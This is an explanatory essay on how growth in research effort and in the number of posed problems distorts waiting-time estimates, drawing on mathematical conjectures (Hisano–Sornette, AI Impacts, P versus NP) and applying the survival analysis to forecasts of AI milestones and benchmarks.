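# Does growth in the number of researchers hide how hard AI milestones are? Separating research effort from difficulty in timeline forecasts

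## Why a growing research field makes waiting times hard to read

The waiting time of a research problem is the number of years from when someone first poses it, or pursues it as a goal, to when someone solves it. Forecasters collect waiting times because they look like evidence about the future. If earlier milestones (defined achievements with a date, such as a proved conjecture or a test on which a machine reaches human level) took thirty years on average, then thirty years seems a fair first guess for the next one. That guess assumes that every year contains the same amount of research, but a year of mathematics or artificial intelligence contains far more work now than it did in 1960. A record of waiting times therefore mixes the difficulty of the problems with the number of people who were working on them. Hisano and Sornette (2012) ran into this problem in *On the distribution of time-to-proof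 of mathematical conjectures*. It also affects forecasts of AI milestones, probably more severely.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Statistical methods for waiting times come largely from medicine, where the wait is usually for a death or a relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes such data with two linked quantities, the survival curve and the hazard rate. For research problems, the survival curve is the share still unsolved after a given time, and the hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. If 200 problems are open at the start of a year and researchers solve two of them by December, the hazard rate for that year is 1%.

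Take a field of 100 researchers who all work on one problem, each with a 0.01% chance of solving it in any given year. Together they give it a hazard of 1%. The chance that the problem is still open after one year is 99%, after two years 99% of 99%, and after a century about 37%. In continuous time this becomes the formula

S(t) = e^(−ht)

where S(t) is the share of such problems still open after t years. The mean wait is 1/h, here 100 years. The half-life, the time by which half of such problems have fallen, is 0.69/h, or 69 years. The mean is longer because a few problems hold out for a very long time: 5% are still open after 300 years.

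Now give the field 200 researchers. The hazard is 2%, the mean wait 50 years and the half-life 35, though the problem is no easier than before. On average it still takes 10,000 researcher-years, which 100 people supply in a century and 200 people in half of one. The running total of research spent up to some date is the cumulative effort, E, and the amount of it that a problem turns out to need is the problem's difficulty. In this example the survival curve can do without years altogether. It is e^(−0.0001E) for both fields. (Two hundred people may duplicate one another's work and achieve less than twice as much. The example ignores that.)

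A constant hazard is the simplest case, but a hazard can also change over time. In Clark and colleagues' example of 825 women with ovarian cancer, about a third died within a year of diagnosis, and the hazard fell afterwards. The hazard for a list of research problems can also fall, even if each problem's own hazard stays constant, because the easy ones are solved first and the hard ones remain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same formula to task length instead of calendar time. If an AI agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of work, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

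If a problem posed in 1990 is still open in 2026, we know only that its waiting time exceeds 36 years. Statisticians call this censoring. Leaving out such problems makes waiting times look too short. Suppose researchers solved one problem after 10 years and another after 20, while three others are still open at ages 15, 30 and 40. The solved problems took 15 years on average, but that average ignores the three open ones. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard remedy, counts each open problem for as long as we have observed it. At 10 years, one of the five problems is solved, which leaves 4/5 open. The 15-year-old problem then drops out of the count, and at 20 years one of the remaining three is solved. The estimated share still open after 20 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

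### When the field poses more problems each year

Growth misleads in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first comes from posing growth, a, the yearly growth in the number of new problems. Suppose the hazard stays at 1% forever and the field poses 2% more new problems each year, about the rate Hisano and Sornette measured for conjectures. Half of all the problems ever posed are then less than 35 years old. A young problem can be among the solved ones only if it was solved quickly, while slower problems posed at the same time are still open and don't yet count.

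The same paper gives a formula for the size of the distortion. If the number of problems posed grows at rate a, the frequency of a wait of τ years among solved problems is the true frequency multiplied by e^(−aτ). With a hazard of 1% a year and 2% annual growth in problems posed, the solved problems appear to have a hazard of 3%, and their average wait is 33 years instead of the true mean of 100.

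Epidemiologists know this error well from estimating delays during outbreaks, such as the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that recent infections are overrepresented in the data while cases are rising, which makes the estimated delays too short, and that the estimates are too long when cases are falling.

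The dates alone are enough to correct this, provided the list includes the open problems. Suppose a list in the example above has 300 problems. About 100 have been solved, after an average wait of 33 years, and the other 200 are still open, with an average age of 33 years as well. Together they have been open for about 10,000 years, and 100 solutions in 10,000 years is a hazard of 1% a year, the true figure. The Kaplan–Meier estimator also accounts for open problems, and it works when the hazard isn't constant.

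The proviso is hard to meet in practice. Charniga and colleagues distinguish censoring from truncation, where a case enters the data only once the final event has happened. A list of famous theorems is truncated because it includes only conjectures that were eventually proved. Analysts can correct for truncation, but the method Charniga and colleagues recommend did poorly in simulations that combined very rapid growth with long delays. Clark and colleagues add the condition that cases lost from the data must have the same prospects as those that remain. This condition fails if, for example, a conjecture was forgotten because it looked hopeless.

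### When more people work on each problem

Those corrections assume that the true distribution of waits stays the same, as Charniga and colleagues generally do for an outbreak. That is usually reasonable for an infection, because a virus doesn't incubate faster when more people have it. But a research problem may well be solved sooner when more people work on it, and this is the other way growth misleads. This effect depends on input growth, g, the yearly growth rate of whatever the field puts into research, whether people, computing power, or work by AI systems.

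Go back to the 100 researchers with their 0.01% chances and let their number grow.

| Yearly growth in researchers | Years until half of such problems fall | Researcher-years spent on each by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 6,900 |
| 2% | 43 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 21 | 6,900 |

The difficulty is the same in every row, but someone who has only the dates will see half-lives of 69, 43 and 21 years and may conclude that the last field chose easier problems. No statistical method can rule this out from the dates alone. Suppose one field has 200 researchers with a 0.01% chance each, and another has 100 researchers with a 0.02% chance each because their problem is half as hard. Both fields have a hazard of 2%, so their records will look alike unless we also know how much work went into each.

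Even a count of every researcher in a field may not show how much effort each problem gets, and that effort is what matters. If the numbers of researchers and open problems both double, each problem gets as much attention as before, and its hazard (the chance that it is solved in a given year, if it hasn't been already) need not change. This may be partly true of mathematics, but it is not true of a field where new researchers concentrate on a few famous goals.

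The two errors also push a naive forecast in opposite directions. Averaging the waits for solved problems makes the next wait look too short, while ignoring growth in research effort makes it look too long, because fewer people were working during the earlier waits. The errors can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Why it matters for AI

Many AI forecasts extend past rates of progress, but those rates came while research input was growing very fast, and that growth may not continue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect one well-known trend. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every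 seven months, while the computing power that AI developers used for research and training also grew exponentially. In the paper's model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents will reach one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies.

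Their model assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research by doing it themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts for that reason in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Before the revision, the most bullish of these forecasters gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected it in 2027.

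Forecasters can underestimate progress even after noticing that it has sped up. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own predictions for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; it scored 94% by September 2026. He explains this partly by saying that progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the slower and faster trends.

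Human-level AI, the goal that interests people most, has no record of past waits. Researchers have pursued it since a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, and Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* deliberately starts from little more than the inputs to that research and the "binary fact that we have not yet built AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a program able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person). In survival analysis, this is a single censored observation, 64 years long at the end of 2020, and we can't learn much from it. If the hazard had been 5% a year, there was only a 4% chance of waiting that long without success, so a constant hazard that high looks unlikely. But the chance is 53% with a hazard of 1% and 94% with a hazard of 0.1%, so one observation hardly separates those two, although they imply mean waits of 100 and 1,000 years.

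Smaller milestones are more useful because there are many of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about milestones such as an AI building a payment processing site from scratch or writing a song that passes for a popular musician's. Each milestone can have its own date, and together the dates form a distribution. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, provide even more dates. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) followed 52 benchmarks and found that models had passed 80% accuracy on 27. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. This is an extreme case of posing growth. Nearly all the censored benchmarks were less than two years old, so the fact that models hadn't yet passed 80% on them showed very little about how hard they were.

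A benchmark can seem difficult because it is new. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores had become too close to tell apart. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less prone to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explained the difference.

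Their figures also make a single constant hazard hard to believe. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated. At a constant hazard, at least three quarters of those older than five years should have been saturated, but only 55% were. The groups are small, but the likely reasons for the gap would affect any list of AI milestones. Some benchmarks are much harder than others. The study also covered only benchmarks still in active use. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers tend to drop a test once their models do well on it, so the old benchmarks that remain are disproportionately the hard ones. People also write new benchmarks because the old ones have been saturated, and they deliberately make them harder.

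There are five main views of what such records can show. The first is that growth in the number of researchers hides the true distribution of waits so well that the dates support almost no conclusions. The second is that calendar time is good enough, because a constant hazard fits the dates of mathematical conjectures closely, as Bergal found in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The third is that this constant hazard is evidence of how success depends on effort. If effort grew exponentially while the hazard stayed flat, each doubling of cumulative effort must have added about the same chance of success, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. The fourth is that waits should be measured in researcher-years or computing power instead of years, so that a forecast speeds up or slows down with the expected input. The fifth, from economics, is that one can measure difficulty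 directly by comparing how much a technology has improved with how much research went into it.

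## The view that growth hides the true distribution

In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a set of predictions about future discoveries, including one by Arbesman and Courtland about P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. Arbesman and Courtland looked up how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 other problems, approximated the distribution of those times, and estimated that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024.

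Readers argued about the method on the magazine's website, and one objected that it used only solved problems. In February 2011 the magazine printed a more formal objection from Bolton. Forecasting from a distribution of past waits assumes that the process behind them is stationary, meaning its probabilities stay the same over time. Bolton doubted this because the waits spanned decades and centuries during which the number of mathematicians had grown a great deal and their methods had arguably improved.

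Hisano and Sornette tried to answer both objections with more data and a model of growth. Their 2013 paper in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*, has a more cautious title than the preprint. They reach the mostly negative conclusion that the growth of the human population, and arguably that of mathematicians, "essentially hides the true distribution" of waits. They nevertheless offer a best guess of a 1% chance of proof per year and a forecast for P versus NP, though neither number holds up as well as the negative conclusion.

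### The data

Wikipedia's list of conjectures had about 160 entries at the time. Hisano and Sornette searched for the year each conjecture was first stated and the year it was proved or disproved. They couldn't date 16 of them. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

The number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year from 1850 to 2000, tripling every 55 years. (The preprint's formula for this growth must contain a misprint, since it gives about 15 conjectures by 2000. A separate fit to the conjectures that mathematicians later settled also shows 2% growth and gives a sensible total.) The preprint had no count of mathematicians, so it used world population instead. An exponential curve fitted to population grew by 1.8% a year, and the preprint took the similarity as a sign that the number of conjectures grows because the number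 of mathematicians does. In its model, each mathematician poses new conjectures at a constant rate, so the number posed grows with the number of mathematicians.

### Why long waits disappear

Suppose that mathematicians pose r₀e^(at) conjectures in year t, where a is the posing growth, and that a share f(τ) of them will take τ years to solve. This share is the true distribution, and the model assumes it is the same for every generation of conjectures. Those solved in year t after a wait of τ years date from year t − τ, when mathematicians were posing fewer. Their number is therefore

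r₀e^(a(t−τ)) × f(τ) = r₀e^(at) × e^(−aτ) f(τ)

The factor r₀e^(at) depends on the year of the solution, not on the wait. Adding up the solutions from all years does not change the proportions of different waits, so among solved conjectures the frequency of a wait of τ years is proportional to e^(−aτ) f(τ).

The factor e^(−aτ) shrinks so quickly that it hides most differences between one slowly declining f and another. Suppose a list has ten conjectures that took about 100 years. If waits of about 200 years are in truth equally common, the list should contain an average of 1.4 conjectures that took that long. If the longer wait is half as common, the average is 0.7, and if it is a quarter as common, 0.3. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives 0.5. An actual list would contain none, one or perhaps two such conjectures under any of these assumptions, so nobody could tell from the count which was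 right.

Open conjectures don't provide much evidence about long waits either. Estimating what share of problems stays unsolved for 200 years requires problems posed at least 200 years ago. With 2% growth, these make up less than 2% of the total, or two or three in a list of 144. A similar list ten times as long would still include only about 26.

This argument is strong for long waits, the tail of the distribution, but much weaker for short ones. In the same model, 86% of conjectures are less than a century old, and their dates show how many were resolved in the first few decades, provided the list is reasonably complete.

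Hisano and Sornette showed how little can be determined about the tail by simulating lists of conjectures. They drew posing dates at random, with 2% growth, and drew each conjecture's wait from a chosen distribution. They tried four families of distribution, adjusting each to make the simulated list as close as possible to the real one. The exponential has a constant hazard. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity that drifts steadily with random fluctuations takes to reach a threshold. The Burr type III has a very long tail with the parameters they chose. Those parameters imply the following.

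| Distribution | Mean wait (years) | Half solved after (years) | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 69 | 37% | 0.005% |
| Lognormal | 137 | 67 | 37% | 1% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 72 | 60 | 20% | almost none |
| Burr type III | infinite | 15 | 25% | 9% |

The authors found no significant difference in how well the four distributions fit. Those with an exponential tail seemed to do slightly better, and the authors chose the exponential because it is the simplest. But the mean wait, the number most people would want from such a study, ranges from 72 years to infinity across the four. It is infinite for the Burr distribution because a few conjectures stay open so long that the average never settles. The Burr distribution also implies that half of all conjectures are resolved within 15 years. The data could hardly be used to test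 this, because the authors had removed every wait shorter than 20 years before fitting.

### Where the estimate of 1% a year comes from

They removed the short waits because the list looked incomplete. Since f must eventually decline, the curve for solved conjectures should fall at least as fast as e^(−aτ), and the same reasoning applies to the ages of open ones. On the full list, the curve for open conjectures lay above this limit, so they concluded that many conjectures with waits between a few years and a few decades were missing. Conjectures become famous enough for a Wikipedia list partly by resisting attempts to solve them, so the list tends to omit those that were solved quickly or that nobody has worked on for long. Each simulation had to reproduce the ratio of 42 solved to 80 open conjectures that remained after the cut-off.

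The ratio is enough to give their answer without any simulation. If the hazard is a constant h and the record is long, the open and the solved conjectures both end up growing at the same rate a as the conjectures posed. Each year mathematicians solve a share h of the open ones, which adds h × open to the solved total. But that total is growing at rate a, so the addition must also equal a × solved. Hence

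solved / open = h / a

With 42 solved, 80 open and a = 0.02, the hazard is 0.0105, close to the paper's best-fit value of 0.01. The estimate may therefore not depend on the shape of the curves, which was supposed to reveal the distribution. Any error in the growth rate of posed conjectures also affects the estimate. If the true rate were 0.03 because the list lacks many recent conjectures, the same ratio of solved to open conjectures would give a hazard of 0.016.

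The cut-off also affects the answer, though under the model it shouldn't. With a constant hazard, the waits of solved conjectures and the ages of open ones both follow an exponential distribution with rate a + h, here 3% a year, so a cut-off at 20 years should remove the same 45% from each group. It removed 18 of the 60 solved conjectures but only 4 of the 84 open ones, where the model predicts about 38. Without the cut-off, the ratio is 60 to 84, which gives a hazard of 1.4% and a mean wait of 70 years, compared with 95 years with the cut-off. A cut-off is a reasonable response to an incomplete list, but there is no strong reason to set it at 20 years.

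The shape of the curves is also a problem. Beyond 20 years, both should still fall at 3% a year, but Hisano and Sornette report that both lie on the 2% line, apart from the four longest waits. On a 3% line, about 11 of the 122 remaining conjectures would have waits or ages above 100 years, compared with about 25 on a 2% line. Hisano and Sornette also note that half a dozen solved conjectures depart clearly from their best model.

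Posing growth below 2% could reconcile the numbers. If the two rates must add up to 2% and their ratio stays at 42 to 80, the hazard is 0.7% and posing growth is 1.3%. The mean wait is then 145 years and the half-life about 100 years, not far from the 117 years Bergal later found with a survival curve for a different list. But posing growth of 1.3% contradicts the 2% that Hisano and Sornette measured.

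Another possibility is that the hazard falls with age. If old conjectures are mostly hard ones that are hardly ever solved, f declines very slowly in the tail, and the curves approach the 2% line, as observed. The paper argues instead that the waits of solved conjectures and the ages of open ones have the same distribution, and that this confirms an exponential. A constant hazard does make the two curves coincide. But they also nearly coincide when f has a long tail, because growth then determines most of the shape of each curve and both lie close to e^(−aτ).

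The list may also contain too many old conjectures, which would flatten both curves for reasons unrelated to the hazard. With 122 conjectures and an unknown rule for which ones become famous, we cannot tell these explanations apart from the data. We can conclude only that about a third of the listed conjectures were solved, which is consistent with a hazard of around 1% a year for conjectures up to about a century old.

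### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette ended by returning to Arbesman and Courtland's question. They gave P versus NP a 41% chance of solution by 2024 and called the original 50% rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. They say that the figure combines the 1% hazard with the growth of the mathematical population. In fact it contains no growth. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and

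1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%

This is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years. P versus NP was still unsolved in 2012, after 41 of those years. With a constant hazard, the years already passed don't affect the chance of a solution in the remaining 12, so under the authors' own model a forecast made in 2012 should have been 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

The correction matters more than the choice among their four distributions. For a problem still open at age 41, the lognormal gives a 12% chance of solution within 12 years, the Burr distribution 9% and the inverse Gaussian 21%. The correction also makes it unnecessary to settle when the problem began. Lipton and Regan (2019) point out in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* that the problem could be dated to 1956, when Kurt Gödel described it in a letter to John von Neumann. Counting from 1956 would raise the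 41% to 49% but leave the 11% unchanged, because under a constant hazard the chance of solution doesn't depend on how long a problem has been open.

Lipton and Regan find that irrelevance hard to accept. They compare the constant hazard with a rule borrowed from the Doomsday argument, which is controversial reasoning about how long humanity will last. If someone comes across a thing at a random moment of its existence, there is a 75% chance that the moment isn't in the last quarter. So there is a 75% chance that the thing will last at least another third of its present age. An 87-year-old conjecture should then have a 75% chance of staying open for at least 29 more years, and a 1% hazard gives almost exactly the same chance. The gap between the two methods widens for older conjectures. One that has been open for 300 years has a 75% chance of staying open for another century under the Doomsday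 rule, compared with 37% under the constant hazard.

Lipton and Regan concede that the constant hazard is based on data, while their Doomsday rule is generic. The rule also assumes that people learn about a conjecture at a random moment, which they don't. Lipton heard of P versus NP within months of Cook's paper, and the rule would have misled him badly. But the disagreement is about conjectures more than a century old, for which there is the least data. The Doomsday rule gives a hazard of 1/t at age t, which is 1% a year at 100 years and a third of that at 300. It is one of the slowly declining distributions that growth makes hard to tell apart. Applied to P versus NP in 2012, it gives a 23% chance that the problem would be solved by 2024.

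Lipton and Regan also say that a hazard of 2% fits even better once the short waits are excluded, and that the conflict then begins at 43 years. They misread the graph, because its 2% line is the limit set by growth in the posing of conjectures. The line would be there even if mathematicians hardly ever solved an old conjecture.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. This hardly tests any of the forecasts, because the outcome had an 89% chance under the 11% forecast and a 50% chance under the original one.

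### How fast the number of mathematicians grew

Hisano and Sornette acknowledged that world population probably understates the number of mathematicians. Population also grew more slowly than their 1.8% figure suggests. They fitted it with an exponential plus a constant of 0.55 billion people, and only the exponential part grows at 1.8%. The total grew by an average of about 1.25% a year between 1850 and 2000, the period for which they measured the growth in conjectures. At that rate population doubles in 55 years, compared with 35 years for conjectures, which grew at 2%. The close match between the growth rates they reported is partly a result of how they fitted the population curve.

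Better data exist for the later part of the period. Brunson, Fassino and colleagues (*Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network*, 2012) used *Mathematical Reviews*, a database meant to cover the mathematical literature of every country. The number of authors grew by about 4% a year between 1985 and 2009, and a similar calculation for the six decades from 1940 gave 4.3%. At 4.3% a year, the number of authors grows 13-fold in sixty years, compared with just over threefold at the 2% that Hisano and Sornette used for conjectures.

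The number of authors only approximates the number of working mathematicians. Brunson and colleagues found that an exponential described the growth poorly because the growth rate was rising, and that many people who published only once entered the database after 2000. Publications grew by only 2.6% a year between 1985 and 2009. *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) gives a similar rate, about 3% a year, for journal articles between 2006 and 2012. The average paper had more authors by then, so the number of authors rose faster than the number of papers.

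Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, used a random sample of 401 author profiles from the same database to estimate that the total number of authors rose from 334,000 in 2005 to 521,000 in 2026, or about 2% a year. That total includes everyone who has ever published, dead or alive, so its growth may differ a good deal from growth in the number of active mathematicians. About a third of the sample had written a single paper. The most common main field was operations research, at 8.5%, while number theory, the source of many famous conjectures, accounted for under 2%. Most of the people in these counts have probably never worked on any of the 144 conjectures, and nobody knows whether the number of people working on them grew at the same pace as the profession.

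The relevant profession for P versus NP is computer science, which grew far more quickly. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that the number of people publishing in a year rose from 4,865 to 35,725 over about two decades, or 10.6% a year. Only a small fraction of these researchers work on the theory of computation, but a model that assumes effort on P versus NP grew in line with world population is still unlikely to be accurate.

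### More mathematicians for each conjecture

If the number of conjectures grew by 2% a year and the number of mathematicians by 4%, the number of mathematicians per conjecture doubled every 35 years. Hisano and Sornette's model leaves out this increase. They draw the time to solve every conjecture, whether it dates from 1850 or 1990, from the distribution that would apply to mathematicians of "constant size, technology and mental prowess". In their model, growth in the profession adds conjectures to the list but doesn't change how much attention each one gets. Their forecast for P versus NP therefore doesn't include growth, which cannot change the prospects of a single problem in their model.

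So they answered only part of Bolton's objection. They allowed for growth in the number of problems, but still assumed that a problem of a given age is as likely to be solved in one century as in another. They knew this was a simplification. If mathematicians have become more productive, they note, the true waiting times decline even faster than the model implies, but detecting this change would require a more realistic account of how conjectures arise. Their curves contain possible evidence of it. Solutions accumulated at 3.5% a year and conjectures at 2%, whereas a constant hazard would eventually make the two grow at the same rate. The evidence is weak because the record may be too short for the rates to have converged, and because the printed formula for solutions gives a negative number of them before the mid-1950s.

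In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether waits had become shorter among 61 conjectures proved since 1960. They averaged the waits for each year with a proof, which gave them 32 points, and found no significant change, although the number of publications had grown exponentially. One might expect recently solved conjectures to have shorter waits if the hazard had risen much. Hisano and Sornette's model predicts no change if f and the growth rate of newly posed conjectures stay constant, because solved conjectures then have the same mix of waits in every year, whatever the value of f.

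This is a weak test, though. The waits in the list range from two years for the art gallery problem, which asks how many guards are needed to watch a room of a given shape, to 387 years for Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. A single very long wait can dominate the average for its year. The list also leaves out open conjectures, so a moderate change in the hazard could easily have gone unnoticed. The steady waits alone don't imply that knowledge grows linearly, though Kang and colleagues take them as support for that idea. If mathematicians pose 2% more conjectures each year and solve them after the same delays, they also produce 2% more proofs each year.

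P versus NP illustrates how much a rising hazard would matter. If its annual hazard had been 1% in 1971 and had grown by 2% a year, in step with the number of mathematicians per conjecture, it would have reached 2.3% by 2012. The chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024 would then have been 27%, compared with 11% if the hazard had stayed at 1%.

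## The view that calendar time is good enough

That last calculation depends on a growth rate nobody has measured. If effort on P versus NP had grown by 4% a year instead of 2%, the chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024 would have been about 55%. *Progress Studies in Mathematics*, which looks at new doctorates, reports that all sources on the size of the field are incomplete, especially outside the United States. A forecaster who uses only dates leaves out real growth in effort, but avoids a guess that can move the answer from 11% to 55%.

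Leaving research effort out of a forecast may not matter much. If the number of people working on a problem doubles while each person's chance of solving it halves, perhaps because the obvious approaches have already failed, the hazard stays the same and a forecast based on dates alone is still right.

Kang and colleagues have some evidence of such an offset besides the steady waits for proofs. They calculated an index of knowledge from the pattern of citations among 213 million publications. The number of publications grew exponentially but the index grew almost linearly, so the average new paper added less and less to it. However, the index is new, and they acknowledge that it isn't yet widely accepted. Falling returns per paper also needn't exactly balance the growth in researchers.

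### The AI Impacts study

In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. In 2020 the group updated the list and estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age, using the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open conjecture only up to its present age.

Here are five invented conjectures as they stood in 2020, in order of how long they had been open.

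| Conjecture | Posed | Outcome | Years open | Number under observation at that age | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1990 | solved 2010 | 20 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 1850 | solved 1890 | 40 | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| C | 1950 | open | 70 | 3 | 60% |
| D | 1900 | solved 2000 | 100 | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | 1880 | open | 140 | 1 | 30% |

Conjecture C drops out of the calculation after 70 years. This doesn't lower the curve, but it means that D's solution at 100 years removes half of the remaining share instead of a third. There is no estimate beyond 140 years.

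Adding twenty conjectures that mathematicians posed after 2005 and haven't solved would lower the proportion solved from three in five to three in 25. The curve wouldn't move, because all twenty leave the calculation before the first solution at 20 years. The method corrects for growth in the number of problems posed by comparing each conjecture only with others that reached the same age, so having many young conjectures doesn't distort the estimate for older ages.

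The method has no similar correction for effort. Conjecture B was 20 years old in 1870 and A was 20 years old in 2010. The method treats those as equivalent years of research, although far more mathematicians were working in 2010. If every open conjecture had a hazard of 0.5% a year until 1950 and 1% afterwards, because twice as many people were working on each, and the number of conjectures posed each year grew by 2% annually, about a quarter of the years that conjectures had spent open by 2020 would fall before 1950. The estimated hazard would then be about 0.87%. The curve would still look almost perfectly exponential, because the mix of early and late years is nearly the same at every age. So a good exponential fit doesn't show that the hazard stayed constant through history.

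Bergal reports that an exponential with a half-life of 117 years matches the curve closely, which implies a hazard of about 0.6% a year and a mean wait of about 170 years. Any open conjecture on the list, whatever its age, would have a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year would raise that to 10%, although their list also came from Wikipedia. A rule based only on dates has few sources of error, but the choice of conjectures is one.

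The curve is weakest at its far end. It reaches zero at 750 years, and the fit omits that point because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. The last hundred years of the curve also contain few conjectures, a limitation noted in the study.

Its other warnings are about memory. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the estimated hazard too high. Very hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make the estimate too low. People may also remember very recent solutions better than older ones. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so we can't say whether 0.6% is too high or too low, even as a description of the past.

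The stated reason for applying the result to AI is only that, if open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones, the time it takes to solve mathematical problems may help in forming a first guess. Davidson rounds the hazard to 1/170 a year. He considers these the best data among his comparisons for artificial general intelligence but the least informative, because he doubts that developing it is much like proving a conjecture.

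### Rules for events that have never happened

A forecaster who rejects that comparison has no list to use instead. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession was designed for this kind of ignorance. It starts by treating every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S successes in N trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1)/(N + 2). If all N trials failed, the chance that the next one also fails is therefore (N + 1)/(N + 2).

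But research doesn't come in discrete trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem using the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. From the same record, a seismologist would get a 67% chance of another quiet decade by counting the decade as one trial, but 52% by counting each year as a trial.

One way out, which they credit to Eric Neyman, is to make the trials shorter and shorter until their length stops mattering. Divide each year into k trials. If T years have passed without success, there have been kT failures, and the chance that the next t years also bring nothing is

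(kT + 1)/(kT + 2) × (kT + 2)/(kT + 3) × … × (kT + kt)/(kT + kt + 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, the ones become negligible and k itself cancels, so the chance of no success in the next t years is

T/(T + t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

For the quiet region this gives 50% for another decade, however finely one divides the time.

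Researchers have pursued human-level AI since 1956. At the end of 2026 the wait is about 70 years, so the chance of ten more years without success is 70/80, or 87.5%. That leaves a 12.5% chance of success by the end of 2036, and even odds by 2096. These figures depend heavily on the start date. Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Those dates would give a 28% and a 3% chance of success by the end of 2036.

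None of these figures reflects what AI systems can already do. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the rule only for people without better information. Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues, who use such information, expect much faster progress.

The rule also fails badly when the record is short. It would give a conjecture posed a year ago a 91% chance of being solved within ten years, compared with 6% on Bergal's figures. The formula in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, so the estimated hazard after T empty years is 1/T, which is far too high when T is small. Real events soon outweigh the imaginary one. For large earthquakes in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil compare the ordinary rule with a version that doesn't depend on the length of a trial. With three past earthquakes, the two versions give a 24% and 38% chance of no further earthquake before 2030. With fourteen, they give 40%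 and 44%. A goal that nobody has ever reached provides no such events, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption.

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, derived the same formula differently, from the random-moment argument that Lipton and Regan later applied to conjectures as the Doomsday rule. Gott, an astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, or between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down 20 years later. The paper uses 95% instead of 50%, which, as Gott explained in *New Scientist*, puts a thing's remaining lifetime between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age.

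The formula assumes that a wait has lasted T years so far and that the present is equally likely to be any moment in it. The T years are then a random fraction of the whole wait. At least t more years remain if that fraction is no larger than T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t). This result agrees with Laplace's rule, but the two derivations hardly confirm each other. Sevilla and Erdil note that adding the imaginary success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any moment.

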